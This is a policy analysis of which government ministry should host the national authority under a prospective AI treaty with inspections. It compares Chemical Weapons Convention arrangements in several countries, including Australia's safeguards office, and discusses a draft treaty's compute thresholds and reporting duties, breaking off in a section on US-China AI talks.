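# Which government ministry should host the national authority for an AI treaty

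## What a national authority does and what an AI treaty would ask of it

A national authority is the body that a state designates to carry out a treaty at home and deal with the treaty's international organisation. The term is most familiar from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and has been in force since 1997. The CWC's international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, checks whether states comply. The OPCW deals with governments and has no direct authority over private firms, so each government needs an office to collect information from its companies, receive inspectors and respond to discrepancies in the figures.

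A treaty on advanced AI with international inspections would create the same need. The national authority would need a host, meaning the ministry or agency in which it sits and whose head answers for it. There are four main candidates. The foreign ministry already speaks for the state abroad. A regulator (a public body with statutory power to set or enforce rules for an industry), or the ministry responsible for that industry, already deals with the companies. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. A security agency, which may work in intelligence, defence or cybersecurity, has long experience of keeping secrets.

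The CWC does not specify which ministry should host the national authority. Article VII(4) requires each state to "designate or establish" one as its focal point, the single office through which the inspectorate and other states communicate with the government about the treaty. According to the explanatory note to the OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for governments that have not yet set one up, a government may either give the task to an existing department or create a new body for it. States have "the widest discretion" over size, structure, composition and mandate. They can build one office that does everything, or a small liaison office that leaves most of the work to other departments.

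The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework*, a guide for member states, describes the national authority as a coordinator and not as the only implementer. Customs officers will check shipments and the police will investigate crimes wherever the authority is based. The choice of host still matters, because the authority's staff work with the powers, specialists and habits of secrecy the host already has. An official in a foreign ministry who wants a company's production figures usually has to find somebody else to demand them. A regulator's staff can demand the figures themselves, but may have no standing to explain a late report to another government.

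### How the duties work at one chemical plant

One example is a privately owned plant in France that makes a scheduled chemical, meaning one on the CWC's lists of toxic chemicals and their precursors. France is a convenient case because its government has divided the work among several ministers, and the OPCW describes the division in detail.

Member states report every year on the past and expected activities of such plants. In France, the minister of industry compiles the figures from civilian sites, puts them into the required format and sends them to the foreign minister, who is the national authority and forwards them to The Hague. The defence minister compiles the figures from military sites, and the minister responsible for customs handles exports. A report of treaty-relevant facilities and activities that a state compiles from its companies and submits to the inspectorate is called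 a declaration.

Later, the OPCW may send a team for a routine inspection, which checks a declared site against its declaration and implies no accusation. The notice goes to the foreign ministry, which acknowledges it and forwards it without delay to the ministry concerned. The foreign ministry also keeps the list of inspectors likely to come to France, and can accept or reject them after an advisory committee gives its opinion. Under the OPCW's template, national officials accompany the team and help it obtain documents. The OPCW also advises governments to make plants keep the records behind their declarations, so that an inspector can trace a figure back to its origin. The final report goes to the foreign ministry, which passes it to the other ministers. The foreign ministry also receives the query if the plant's export figures do not match what the importing country declared.

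The plant manager in this example may never speak to the diplomat, who may never see a reactor. The arrangement depends on two ministries passing documents to each other, and at each handover they can get a figure wrong or miss a deadline.

The OPCW's note lists eleven functions that every member state must be able to perform. Four are liaison: communicating with the OPCW and answering its requests for clarification, cooperating with other member states, responding to OPCW requests for assistance, and cooperating in the peaceful uses of chemistry. Two are data collection: gathering figures on the production, processing, consumption and trade of chemicals, and submitting the declarations on time. Three are licensing and enforcement: licensing the relevant facilities, controlling imports and exports of scheduled chemicals, and monitoring and enforcing compliance. The other two are supporting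 OPCW inspections and protecting classified information.

The template also shows what powers a government might attach to such a list. It places a secretariat under a board of several ministries, and the secretariat could require any person or company to hand over relevant information. An optional clause would let the secretariat appoint its own national inspectors to visit plants before or between the OPCW's visits. Some countries need less of this than others. A state with no declarable chemical industry has little to license and spends most of its effort on correspondence, whereas a large producer needs staff who can examine a plant's records.

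### The same duties in an AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of an AI treaty with inspections. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, and they concede that the political will for this does not exist. The numbers in the draft are their best guesses. Even so, a milder treaty that only monitored AI development would probably need much of the same machinery, and the draft is specific enough to show what a national authority would do.

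The draft measures two things. One is the size of a training run, the computation that sets a model's internal parameters, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs below 10²² FLOP are free of oversight. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need a report and an approval, and the draft prohibits anything larger, apart from exceptions for activities that the treaty's technical body considers safe. The other is the size of a computing cluster, counted in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must stand in a declared facility. From these two measures follow the reports that a government would owe to the technical body:

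| Event | What the state must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty enters into force | Register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, with location, type and number of chips, serial numbers where available, and connections | Within 120 days, then an update at least every 90 days |
| A company plans a training run above 10²² FLOP | All training code, all training data and an estimate of the total FLOP | Before the run starts |
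| A company wants to move AI chips | Notice of the transfer, at home or abroad | At least 14 days ahead |
| The state discovers an unreported run above the threshold | A report, and a halt to the run | On discovery |

Data collection under an AI treaty would differ from that for chemicals mainly in being more frequent and more sensitive. A chemical plant's figures go to The Hague once a year, whereas a chip register would go out about four times a year. There would also be a separate report for every sizeable training run, and each training-run report would give the inspectorate supervised access to code and data that the company may regard as its most valuable property.

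The two thresholds also leave a gap that the national authority would have to cover. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half of their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At that speed, about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, they would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. A laboratory with exactly 16 chips would therefore have nothing to register but could carry out a reportable run in little more than a week, and an authority that only kept the register would not learn of it.

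A government licenses its own plants under the CWC, but under the draft, on-site inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve each monitored training run in writing. The national government would be left with the job of forbidding runs, stopping them and punishing violations. The technical body may also order a pause in a run that shows worrying behaviour. Someone in the government would have to receive that order and someone would need the legal power to make the company obey it, and these may be different officials in different parts of the government.

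Inspection support would become a permanent job, because the draft replaces occasional visits with continuous verification at declared clusters. Methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and rerunning declared computations to see whether the results agree. The nearest thing to a model audit is the duty to hand over saved copies of a model during training, and the finished model, whenever the technical body requests them. *Article VII*, a variant of the chip-use article on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives the on-site work to a single international agency. In the version by Scher and colleagues, member states do the monitoring and the technical body coordinates it. The difference matters a good deal to a third country, because CWC authorities already receive the staff of an international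 organisation, while letting American and Chinese officials into a private data centre is more delicate.

To protect secrets, the draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility, requires logs of who has seen what, and allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that a few years of serious effort could make this possible. One of their schemes would need special verification hardware in data centres, as well as a data centre that all sides have checked and that can run tests without exposing the underlying data. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites, in which case inspectors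 would have to look beyond a handful of giant ones. If the hardware became available, a national authority would presumably need more engineers and fewer staff to escort inspectors.

The draft gives very little guidance on which part of a government should do this work. Article IX obliges each state to create or empower "a domestic agency", but only for the limits on research, and the draft names no ministry for it. The agency would keep in touch with researchers who work close to the restricted topics, impose penalties, and set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Articles I to IX make "each Party" responsible for the chip register, the training reports and the reception of inspectors, without designating a focal point or an implementing body. The commentary on these articles cites American precedents, including the Department of Energy for contact with researchers,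 Commerce Department rules for industry's duties under the CWC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. These precedents involve three separate parts of one government, so they do not point to a single host. Another proposal is more specific and would give AI safety institutes the power to pause development.

### Binding AI agreements in October 2026

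The first legally binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). It is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but no ratification besides the EU's. Because the convention takes effect only after a waiting period of at least three months, four more ratifications that week would not have brought it into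 force before February 2027.

The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, talks between ministries and a legal review, all of which take longer than a signature. Governments may also be wary of the conference of member states, which would interpret the convention and monitor its implementation once it was in force. If the second explanation is right, a treaty with inspectors may meet more resistance, because this conference can neither inspect nor punish. Member states would send the conference a report within two years of joining and further reports after that.

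Article 26 is the convention's closest equivalent to a national authority. It requires each state to set up or designate one or more bodies to oversee compliance, which must act independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. As with the CWC, each state chooses the body, but the independence requirement points to a different kind of office. An Article 26 body checks its own government as well as others, while a CWC national authority speaks for its government, and nothing in Article VII(4) requires it to be independent of a minister. A country that joined both kinds of treaty might find that the body it had set up for one was unsuitable for the other.

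The convention also excludes most of what an inspectorate for advanced AI would want to see. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion would normally cover training a new model before its release, the activity that Scher and colleagues want inspectors to approve.

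No agreement in force appears to send international inspectors to AI companies or data centres. One of the newer agreements, the Kensington Treaty between Germany and the United Kingdom, entered into force on 8 October 2026. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026), lists AI among the treaty's fields of cooperation, along with defence, quantum technology and space, but does not mention inspections. Evidence about host ministries therefore has to come from chemical and nuclear treaties, from the AI bodies that governments already run, and from proposals that no government has adopted.

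### Four tests for a host

The duties above suggest four things to look for in a host ministry. None is easy to measure, but each has at least one sign that an outsider can observe.

Expertise is the ability of the host's own staff to understand what companies declare and what inspectors find. A practical test is whether they can recompute a declared training total from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, as in the calculation for 16 H100s, and notice when the company's figure is too low, without asking the company to explain it. The OPCW similarly expects chemical authorities to find discrepancies in a declaration before it leaves the country.

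The second test is whether the host has the legal power to compel information, enter premises and punish refusal. The evidence for this is a statute already in force that gives the host these powers by name and sets a penalty for companies that turn its officials away. A promise of help from another department is worth less, because that department has its own priorities and may act slowly.

The host also needs industry trust, meaning that companies are willing to give it accurate and sensitive information because they believe the information will not leak or be used for another purpose. Public statements are a poor measure of this trust, because few companies will openly criticize a body that oversees them. It is better evidence if companies already give the host confidential material voluntarily. However, they may do so because the host cannot punish them, and they may stop once it can.

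Diplomatic accountability is the capacity to speak for the state to other governments and to answer to them for its compliance. In France, for example, the technical ministries prepare the agreements with the OPCW on how inspections at a particular site will run, but the foreign minister signs them. A host passes this test if its head can sign such an agreement, or a formal reply to an accusation, without a second signature from another ministry. Under an AI treaty with resident inspectors, there might be little time to get a second signature. If a night guard refused to let an inspector into a data centre, the state could be in breach before anyone in the capital had heard about it.

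## Where governments have put their chemical weapons authorities

By July 2025, all but one of the CWC's 193 member states had designated or established a national authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The fullest general description of where they put it is in the explanatory note to the OPCW's 2008 model decree. The OPCW wrote that most members had set up an inter-ministerial body and that the foreign ministry most often chaired it. In some countries the defence or industry ministry was the chair, and in a few it was the president's office or the health or environment ministry.

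The note gives no numbers, and nobody appears to have published a count by ministry since. The OPCW reviews national implementation every year, and since 2013 it has measured its members against seven basic requirements. These include definitions, penalties, controls on the trade in chemicals and having a national authority, but none of them concerns which ministry hosts the authority.

The affiliations of delegates in the OPCW's *List of Participants of the Thirtieth Session* (2025) give some indication of where governments put their authorities. In November 2025, the head of Cameroon's authority and the national coordinator of Canada's both came from foreign ministries. The executive secretary of Brazil's authority worked for the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, Cuba sent an official from its office of environmental regulation and safety, and the executive secretary of Algeria's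 inter-ministerial committee worked in the defence ministry. The list can't be used to work out how common each arrangement is. Many countries sent only diplomats from their embassies, so counting delegates would exaggerate the foreign ministries' share.

### A board, a secretariat and two blanks

Under the OPCW's model decree, an inter-ministerial body has a board that makes the decisions and a secretariat that carries them out.

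The suggested board has thirteen members. Eight come from ministries (foreign affairs, defence, environment, agriculture, health, justice, trade and industry), two from the police and customs, and one each from a university, a chamber of commerce and the chemical industry's association. The OPCW modelled this list on boards that many countries already had. The board proposes laws, gives its opinion on any regulation that implements the convention, and helps draft the country's positions at the OPCW. It decides by simple majority or by consensus, whichever the government writes into the decree, and the chair may get a tie-breaking vote.

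The secretariat does the daily work under the board, which picks its coordinator and supervises it. The secretariat handles liaison, declarations and inspections, keeps a register of the companies concerned, and works with the police when it suspects a violation. Under this design, the secretariat is the focal point whichever ministry chairs the board.

The decree leaves blanks for the government to fill in which ministry chairs the board and where the secretariat sits. The secretariat doesn't have to sit in the ministry that chairs the board. In Portugal, the foreign ministry is the national authority, while the secretariat sits in a scientific research institute. Spain put its secretariat in the industry administration, Bolivia in the defence ministry and Panama in the health ministry. Burkina Faso avoided the choice by staffing its secretariat with officials from the ministries on the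 board.

This makes the 2008 pattern harder to interpret, because the OPCW described who chaired the boards. A foreign ministry that holds the chair may have one vote in thirteen and no staff working on declarations. If the industry ministry houses the secretariat, its officials see the companies' figures first and write to the OPCW, although the board can overrule them. The authority then in effect has two hosts, and a company or foreign government may reasonably be unsure which minister is responsible for a mistake.

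A board can also be slow. Thirteen people who meet every few months can settle a draft law, but if the technical body of an AI treaty ordered a pause in a training run, the secretariat would need authority to act before the board could meet.

### Five national arrangements

Pakistan and Malaysia put their authorities in their foreign ministries. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has housed its authority since August 1997, about two months before Pakistan ratified the convention. The Pakistani authority's published contacts are a senior civil servant and a lieutenant colonel who serves as director, so an authority inside a foreign ministry can include people who are not diplomats.

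Malaysia's National Authority for Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC) works from the foreign ministry in Putrajaya but deals with companies directly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Act 2005, companies whose activities exceed the declaration thresholds must file a declaration with the authority every year, and the NACWC warns on its website that failure to do so is an offence. The authority also receives notice of inspections, which can be as short as 24 hours for a facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, the group closest to actual weapons. A foreign ministry can evidently have legal power over companies if parliament grants it.

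India's authority is an office of the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the whole cabinet and is not one of the four main candidates. The authority has a chairperson and eight directors, including officials from the chemicals department and from the Directorate of Revenue Intelligence, which investigates smuggling. It regulates the production and use of listed chemicals, inspects plants under Indian law and escorts foreign inspectors. It would also negotiate how much of a site the inspectors may see in a challenge inspection, which another state can request if it suspects a violation.

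Other Indian departments are also involved. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of India's NACWC, a company needs a licence from the foreign trade directorate to export a Schedule 3 chemical (the least tightly controlled of the listed groups) to a country outside the convention. Within 30 days of the shipment, the company must also inform that directorate, the chemicals department, the foreign ministry and the NACWC.

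In China, an inter-ministerial joint meeting considers major questions, draws up regulations and coordinates the reception of OPCW inspectors, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An implementation office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles the daily work. Provincial governments have their own implementation bodies, as do some cities and counties with a large chemical industry.

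Diplomats from China's foreign ministry take the lead abroad, although the ministry does not name the chair of the joint meeting. An official from its arms control department headed the delegation to the OPCW in November 2025, and the delegation included two officials from the industry ministry's implementation office.

South Africa's national authority was its Council for Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction when *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compared national arrangements. Its members came from the foreign affairs department, the defence ministry, the Atomic Energy Corporation and the chemical, biological, nuclear and space industries, though the membership may have changed since then. Industry members bring technical knowledge, and companies may accept rules more readily if they helped to write them. But having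 seats on the council also gives industry a say over the body that checks it. The OPCW's model board has the same weakness, because two of its thirteen seats are for business.

### What explains the choices

The OPCW attributes the differences between authorities to each country's circumstances: whether it has chemical weapons or plants that made them, whether it has facilities for Schedule 1 chemicals, how much declarable industry and trade it has, and what it can afford. These circumstances explain an authority's size fairly well, since a country with no chemical weapons or declarable industry can often manage without a separate secretariat. They explain less well which ministry hosts the authority.

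Governments have not always chosen the ministry closest to their weapons or chemical plants. India had a weapons stockpile, which it has since destroyed, but chose the Cabinet Secretariat over the defence ministry, which usually guards the weapons. China, which has a large chemical industry and had received 710 inspections by March 2025, chose the industry ministry, as might be expected. Canada declares several categories of plant, including Schedule 1 facilities, but keeps its national coordinator in the foreign ministry.

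Existing law probably matters more. Some governments added the convention's rules to their existing licensing and export-control systems, and left those systems with the ministries that ran them. South Africa's council had seats for the nuclear and space industries, so its remit was clearly wider than chemicals. Tanzman and Kellman also point out that a country's law may not allow one agency to perform every task, or that the agency may lack the expertise. Where the law does allow it, they see an advantage in a single office, because everybody knows who is responsible and the staff can concentrate on the convention. Dividing the work, however, reduces duplication between departments.

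Timing may be the simplest explanation for why some governments chose the foreign ministry. Article VII(4) obliges each state to tell the OPCW which body is its national authority when the convention enters into force for that state, often before the government has a law or knows how many plants it will have to declare. The diplomats who negotiated the treaty already know it, and using them costs little. India set up its authority by a government resolution six days after the convention took effect, and gave it a statutory basis only in 2005.

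Once an office has the files and contacts, governments have little reason to move it. This is conjecture, but it would explain the 2008 pattern even if foreign ministries did the job no better than other ministries. An AI treaty could create a similar rush. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for the first register of computing clusters, and few parliaments could pass a new law in that time.

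### What the pattern can prove

The 2008 pattern shows that governments found it workable, or at least convenient, to let the foreign ministry chair the authority, but not that foreign ministries did the job best. It also counts every country equally. Only 90 members, less than half of the membership, had reported declarable activities for 2024 by the end of March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For many of the others, the work is mostly correspondence, which a foreign ministry can do well. A government with large data centres would learn more from the choices of countries with large chemical industries, but the OPCW's description does not separate them from the rest.

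Better evidence would link the host ministry to results, and the OPCW's Article VII action plan was a good opportunity to look for such a link. In October 2003, the member states agreed that all of them should have the necessary laws and administrative rules by November 2005. Each government was to set target dates for the intermediate steps, while the OPCW's staff would find out what was holding countries back and help them draft laws (Spence, 2005, *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*).

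In a little over a year, ten more governments named a national authority, but the number with comprehensive legislation rose only from 51 to 52. Regions with the same share of authorities also differed widely in legislation. In August 2004, 92 per cent of member states in Eastern Europe had an authority, as did 92 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, but 52 per cent of the Eastern European members had comprehensive legislation, compared with 12 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean.

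The OPCW's director-general said the failures occurred because governments knew too little about the convention, gave it low priority, lacked money and staff, set up authorities late, and had little experience. The choice of ministry was not among these reasons, but it may still have contributed, because an authority in a weak or uninterested ministry could easily end up with low priority and few staff.

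Thränert and Tucker (2007), in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, reported that about 25 countries had declared relevant facilities but still lacked comprehensive legislation. They mention that it is hard to persuade parliamentarians in developing countries to treat the convention as a priority, which is a problem whichever ministry hosts the authority. Five years later, almost every member had an authority, but fewer than half had full legislation. Daoudi, Hart and colleagues (2012), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, concluded that an authority needs both legal power and the capacity to use it.

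| Date | Members with a national authority | Members with legislation on all key points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 82% | 33% | Spence |
| December 2004 | 82% | 31% | Spence |
| July 2012 | 99% | 47% | Daoudi and colleagues |
| July 2025 | 99% | 67% | OPCW |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013. The figures are also based largely on governments' own reports, and Daoudi and colleagues suspected that the situation in 2012 was worse than reported. In 2025, some governments told the OPCW that they had too few staff, high turnover and poor records, which made it hard for them even to assess their own laws.

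Punctuality is easier to observe. Of the 90 members that reported declarable activities for 2024, 69 met the deadline of 31 March 2025 and 21 missed it. Pakistan, Malaysia, India, China, South Africa, Canada, Brazil, Algeria and the United Kingdom all met it, and they were on time again for 2025. The United Kingdom's authority sits in the energy department, according to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Authorities with very different hosts can evidently file on time. Among the late filers, Belgium missed the deadline for 2024 by one day and Kuwait by almost a year.

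No published study appears to isolate the effect of the host on late declarations or weak legislation. A researcher would first have to find out where each of the 90 authorities sits, and whether its chair and secretariat belong to the same ministry. The comparison would have to control for wealth, region and the size of the chemical industry, because a rich country with many plants may be more likely to have both a specialised host and a complete law. Distinguishing a real difference between ministries from chance would probably take many years of data, because only 21 countries filed late in one year, six of them by a week or less.

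Even then, punctuality would be a limited measure of quality, because an authority could meet every deadline with a declaration that left out many of the country's plants. Thränert and Tucker wrote in 2007 that large countries such as China still had many unidentified plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Daoudi and colleagues also note that the imports and exports countries report often don't match.

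## The case for the foreign ministry

The record of the chemical weapons authorities doesn't show that one host does better than another, so the case for the foreign ministry has to rest mainly on argument. A treaty is a promise to other states. If inspectors find 400 undeclared AI chips in a Canadian data centre, a Canadian regulator can fine the company, but the other governments in the treaty will want to know whether Canada has cheated, and they will ask its diplomats. Foreign ministries negotiate treaties, represent their countries in the bodies that run them and deal with accusations. On this view, the national authority belongs in the foreign ministry, because collecting figures and escorting inspectors are only ways of keeping the promise.

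Negotiators also know things about a treaty that its text leaves out. For example, to define a computing cluster, they might spend weeks arguing over whether two rooms of chips joined by a slow connection count as one cluster or two. An official who receives only the finished text has to ask or guess which readings the other side rejected.

A treaty's rules can change after it takes effect. In November 2019, the OPCW's member states agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, and national authorities then had to apply the longer list at home. An AI treaty would probably need such changes more often, because a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model as training methods improve. If the officials who vote on a new threshold work in the same ministry as those who collect the declarations, they can find out before the vote how many more companies would have to report.

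Reciprocity may be the best argument for the foreign ministry. A national authority answers for its own country's data centres, but its government will care at least as much about its rivals' data centres. A regulator that deals only with domestic companies may see little harm in making an inspector wait a day. A foreign ministry that wants inspectors to enter a rival's data centre next month has a reason to let them in promptly at home, because the rival can use any delay to excuse its own.

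### Who is responsible and who can speak

Under international law the state is responsible for complying with a treaty, whichever office does the work. The common argument that the foreign ministry should host the authority because it is responsible for the treaty is therefore mistaken. Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted by the United Nations' International Law Commission in 2001, treats the conduct of any state organ as an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank and whether it belongs to the central government or a province. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has described this rule as one of the cornerstones of the law of state responsibility. If a clerk in an industry ministry leaves a data centre out of the register, the state has submitted a false declaration, as it would have if the foreign minister had made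 the mistake.

A private company is not normally an organ of the state, so a government does not breach the treaty merely because a firm hides a cluster. Whether it is in breach depends on how the treaty words its duties. A government deceived by a company may still have met a duty to take reasonable steps to find every cluster, but it would have breached a duty to submit a complete register.

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may not invoke its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. It can't excuse a breach on the grounds that its foreign ministry has no legal power to enter a data centre, or that parliament hasn't yet passed the act its regulator needs. Moving the authority from one ministry to another therefore has no effect on the state's liability.

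The choice of ministry affects who can speak for the state. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention allows heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers to perform every act involved in concluding a treaty without showing written authorisation. Other ministers usually need it, unless the states concerned clearly meant to do without it. A foreign minister can bind the state even in conversation. In July 1919, Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. Norway later occupied part of the island's east coast, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Ihlen's reply was binding on Norway.

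The foreign minister's power to bind the state is less of an advantage than it used to be. In a 2006 judgment in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, the International Court of Justice observed that states increasingly authorise other representatives to bind them on particular subjects, including ministers with technical portfolios and some officials. A government could therefore authorise its technology minister, or the head of a regulator, to sign agreements with the inspectorate and answer its questions. The Ihlen case also suggests that the foreign minister's power carries a risk, because a minister who doesn't understand training runs could commit the country to something its engineers can't deliver.

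A foreign ministry can respond faster than a regulator to some disputes, but not all. The CWC gives a state no more than ten days to answer another state's request for clarification, and a challenge inspection team can arrive at the border with as little as 12 hours' warning. Suppose that inspectors under an AI treaty measure a data centre's electricity use and conclude that the company did more training than it declared. If the company has miscounted, nobody can answer until engineers have checked its logs, so having the foreign ministry as host saves no time. If everyone accepts the figures but the two governments disagree about whether the work counted as training, the foreign ministry can reply the same day, whereas a regulator would normally want diplomats to clear its answer first. France's foreign ministry doesn't need that clearance, but it still has to wait for the industry ministry's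 figures.

### A regulator inside Australia's foreign affairs department

Australia has tried to get both kinds of speed from one office. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) sits in the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. It is the national authority for the CWC, for the treaty banning nuclear test explosions, and for nuclear safeguards, which are the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

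According to ASNO's published timeline, the government founded the office in 1974 as the Australian Safeguards Office, to carry out Australia's new safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It was first based among nuclear scientists at the Australian Atomic Energy Commission. In 1987, it joined the primary industries and energy portfolio, and Parliament gave it a legal basis and made its director an independent statutory officer. The office moved from Sydney to Canberra in 1990 to be closer to national policymaking. In June 1994, a month after Australia ratified the CWC, the government transferred it to the foreign affairs department.

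Two smaller offices then opened inside it, one for chemical weapons in 1995 and one for the test ban in 1996. The government merged all three under a single director general in August 1998, and a 2003 act formalised the merger. The office's published history gives no reason for the 1994 transfer. The date suggests that the CWC was a factor, but this is a guess.

Australia's foreign ministry received a regulator that already had a statute, trained staff and twenty years of experience, so its diplomats did not have to build one. A government that wanted to copy the arrangement for AI would first need a similarly established office to transfer.

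The Australian Government directory's entry for the *Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office* describes the office as a division of the department, but one whose head, the director general, reports directly to the foreign minister. The director general holds powers under three acts of Parliament and some that the minister delegates. The director general also submits an annual report to Parliament, separate from the department's.

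ASNO has considerable powers over companies. According to its *Nuclear Safeguards Functions*, anyone who possesses or transports nuclear material in Australia needs a permit, and the office also controls the communication of information about sensitive nuclear technology. The second power is more relevant to AI, because a treaty might restrict the sharing of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and can be copied onto a disk. The Australian Government lists the office as a regulator. It regulates transport companies and businesses that make, use or trade in the CWC's scheduled chemicals, among others, and sends the companies' chemical declarations to the OPCW.

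ASNO states on its website that its place in the portfolio of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) "underpins DFAT's diplomatic efforts" and has contributed to Australia's international credibility and influence. This is ASNO's assessment of itself, and it also reflects well on its parent department. The claim is about how a good regulator helps diplomats, and it doesn't address whether working among diplomats improves the regulator, for instance by making declarations more accurate.

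The office's record offers limited support for this case. In 1997, Australia became the first country to bring into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that strengthens IAEA safeguards. Two years later, it was the first to obtain the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Both came after the office moved to foreign affairs, but it had been leading Australia's work on the stronger safeguards since 1993, when it was still in the energy portfolio. Australia also has no nuclear power stations, so there was less to check than in France or Japan.

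The submarine programme that Australia announced with the United Kingdom and the United States in 2021 better illustrates what the placement can do. Australia plans to acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, and since 2023 ASNO has led the negotiations with the IAEA on how safeguards will apply to them. The people who account for nuclear material at home therefore also discuss with the inspectorate what it may see. A government would face a similar problem with a sensitive data centre, and it would help if its negotiators knew which measurements could reveal a secret.

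### Objections, and how far Australia answers them

Diplomats usually change posts every few years, and foreign ministries tend to recruit generalists. Someone who has just learned to spot an implausible training declaration may be posted abroad the next year. Australia's safeguards office, ASNO, handles this problem well. Its timeline lists only four heads since 1987, and John Carlson, who became director in 1989, had no successor until 2010. Its staff includes scientists, engineers and mathematicians as well as diplomats. Six of the ten senior officials named on its website have the title of doctor, although the list doesn't give their subjects. A foreign ministry could probably offer AI specialists similar long-term posts, but they might not accept, because AI companies pay far more than governments do.

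Foreign ministries also tend to have few powers over companies, since diplomacy seldom requires officials to enter a factory. Australia has addressed this problem too, as Malaysia has for its chemical authority, but the US State Department, which is the national authority for the CWC, leaves most of the regulation of companies to the Department of Commerce. Australia took a long time, as its safeguards office had existed for 13 years before Parliament passed its act. The act gave the powers to the director by name, so they survived the transfer from one portfolio to another. A government in a hurry could do the same for AI by giving powers to an office and deciding later which ministry should keep it.

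Australia's example is weakest against the objection that a foreign minister, who has many dealings with the same governments, may be tempted to use one dealing to help another. The ministry might delay correcting a faulty declaration because the correction would be embarrassing a week before a summit. If an ally's inspectors ask to see more of a company's code than the treaty requires, the ministry might persuade the company to agree because it needs the ally's vote elsewhere. Or it might decide not to raise good evidence that a friendly state is hiding a cluster. Each of these decisions can look sensible at the time, and few people outside the ministry would learn of them.

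An independent statutory head makes the first two harder. The director general has legal backing to refuse an order to overlook a violation, and the separate report gives Parliament a chance to notice problems. But he still reports to the foreign minister, the person most likely to be tempted, and holds some of his powers by delegation from that minister. The minister also issued statements of expectations in March 2025 and February 2026, setting out the government's policies and priorities for the office. ASNO publishes these statements, so outsiders can at least see what the minister has asked for in writing.

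An annual report is also a slow safeguard. It could reveal that a correction to a declaration was six months late, but it couldn't prevent the delay, and it is unlikely to include confidential exchanges with other governments. Under any version of this design, the minister would normally still decide whether to accuse a friendly state. The submarine programme adds a different pressure, because the office has to satisfy the IAEA about a project its own government has committed to. ASNO may be managing this well, but its structure alone doesn't guarantee that.

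### Who leads AI diplomacy now

The case for the foreign ministry depends on it negotiating an AI treaty and knowing the text best. But neither foreign ministry is leading the talks between the United States and China, the most important AI talks under way.

Diplomats led the first official talks on AI between China and the United States, held in Geneva in May 2024. The chairs were the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, a US State Department envoy and an official of the US National Security Council, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Officials from China's science and industry ministries and the US Department of Commerce also attended.

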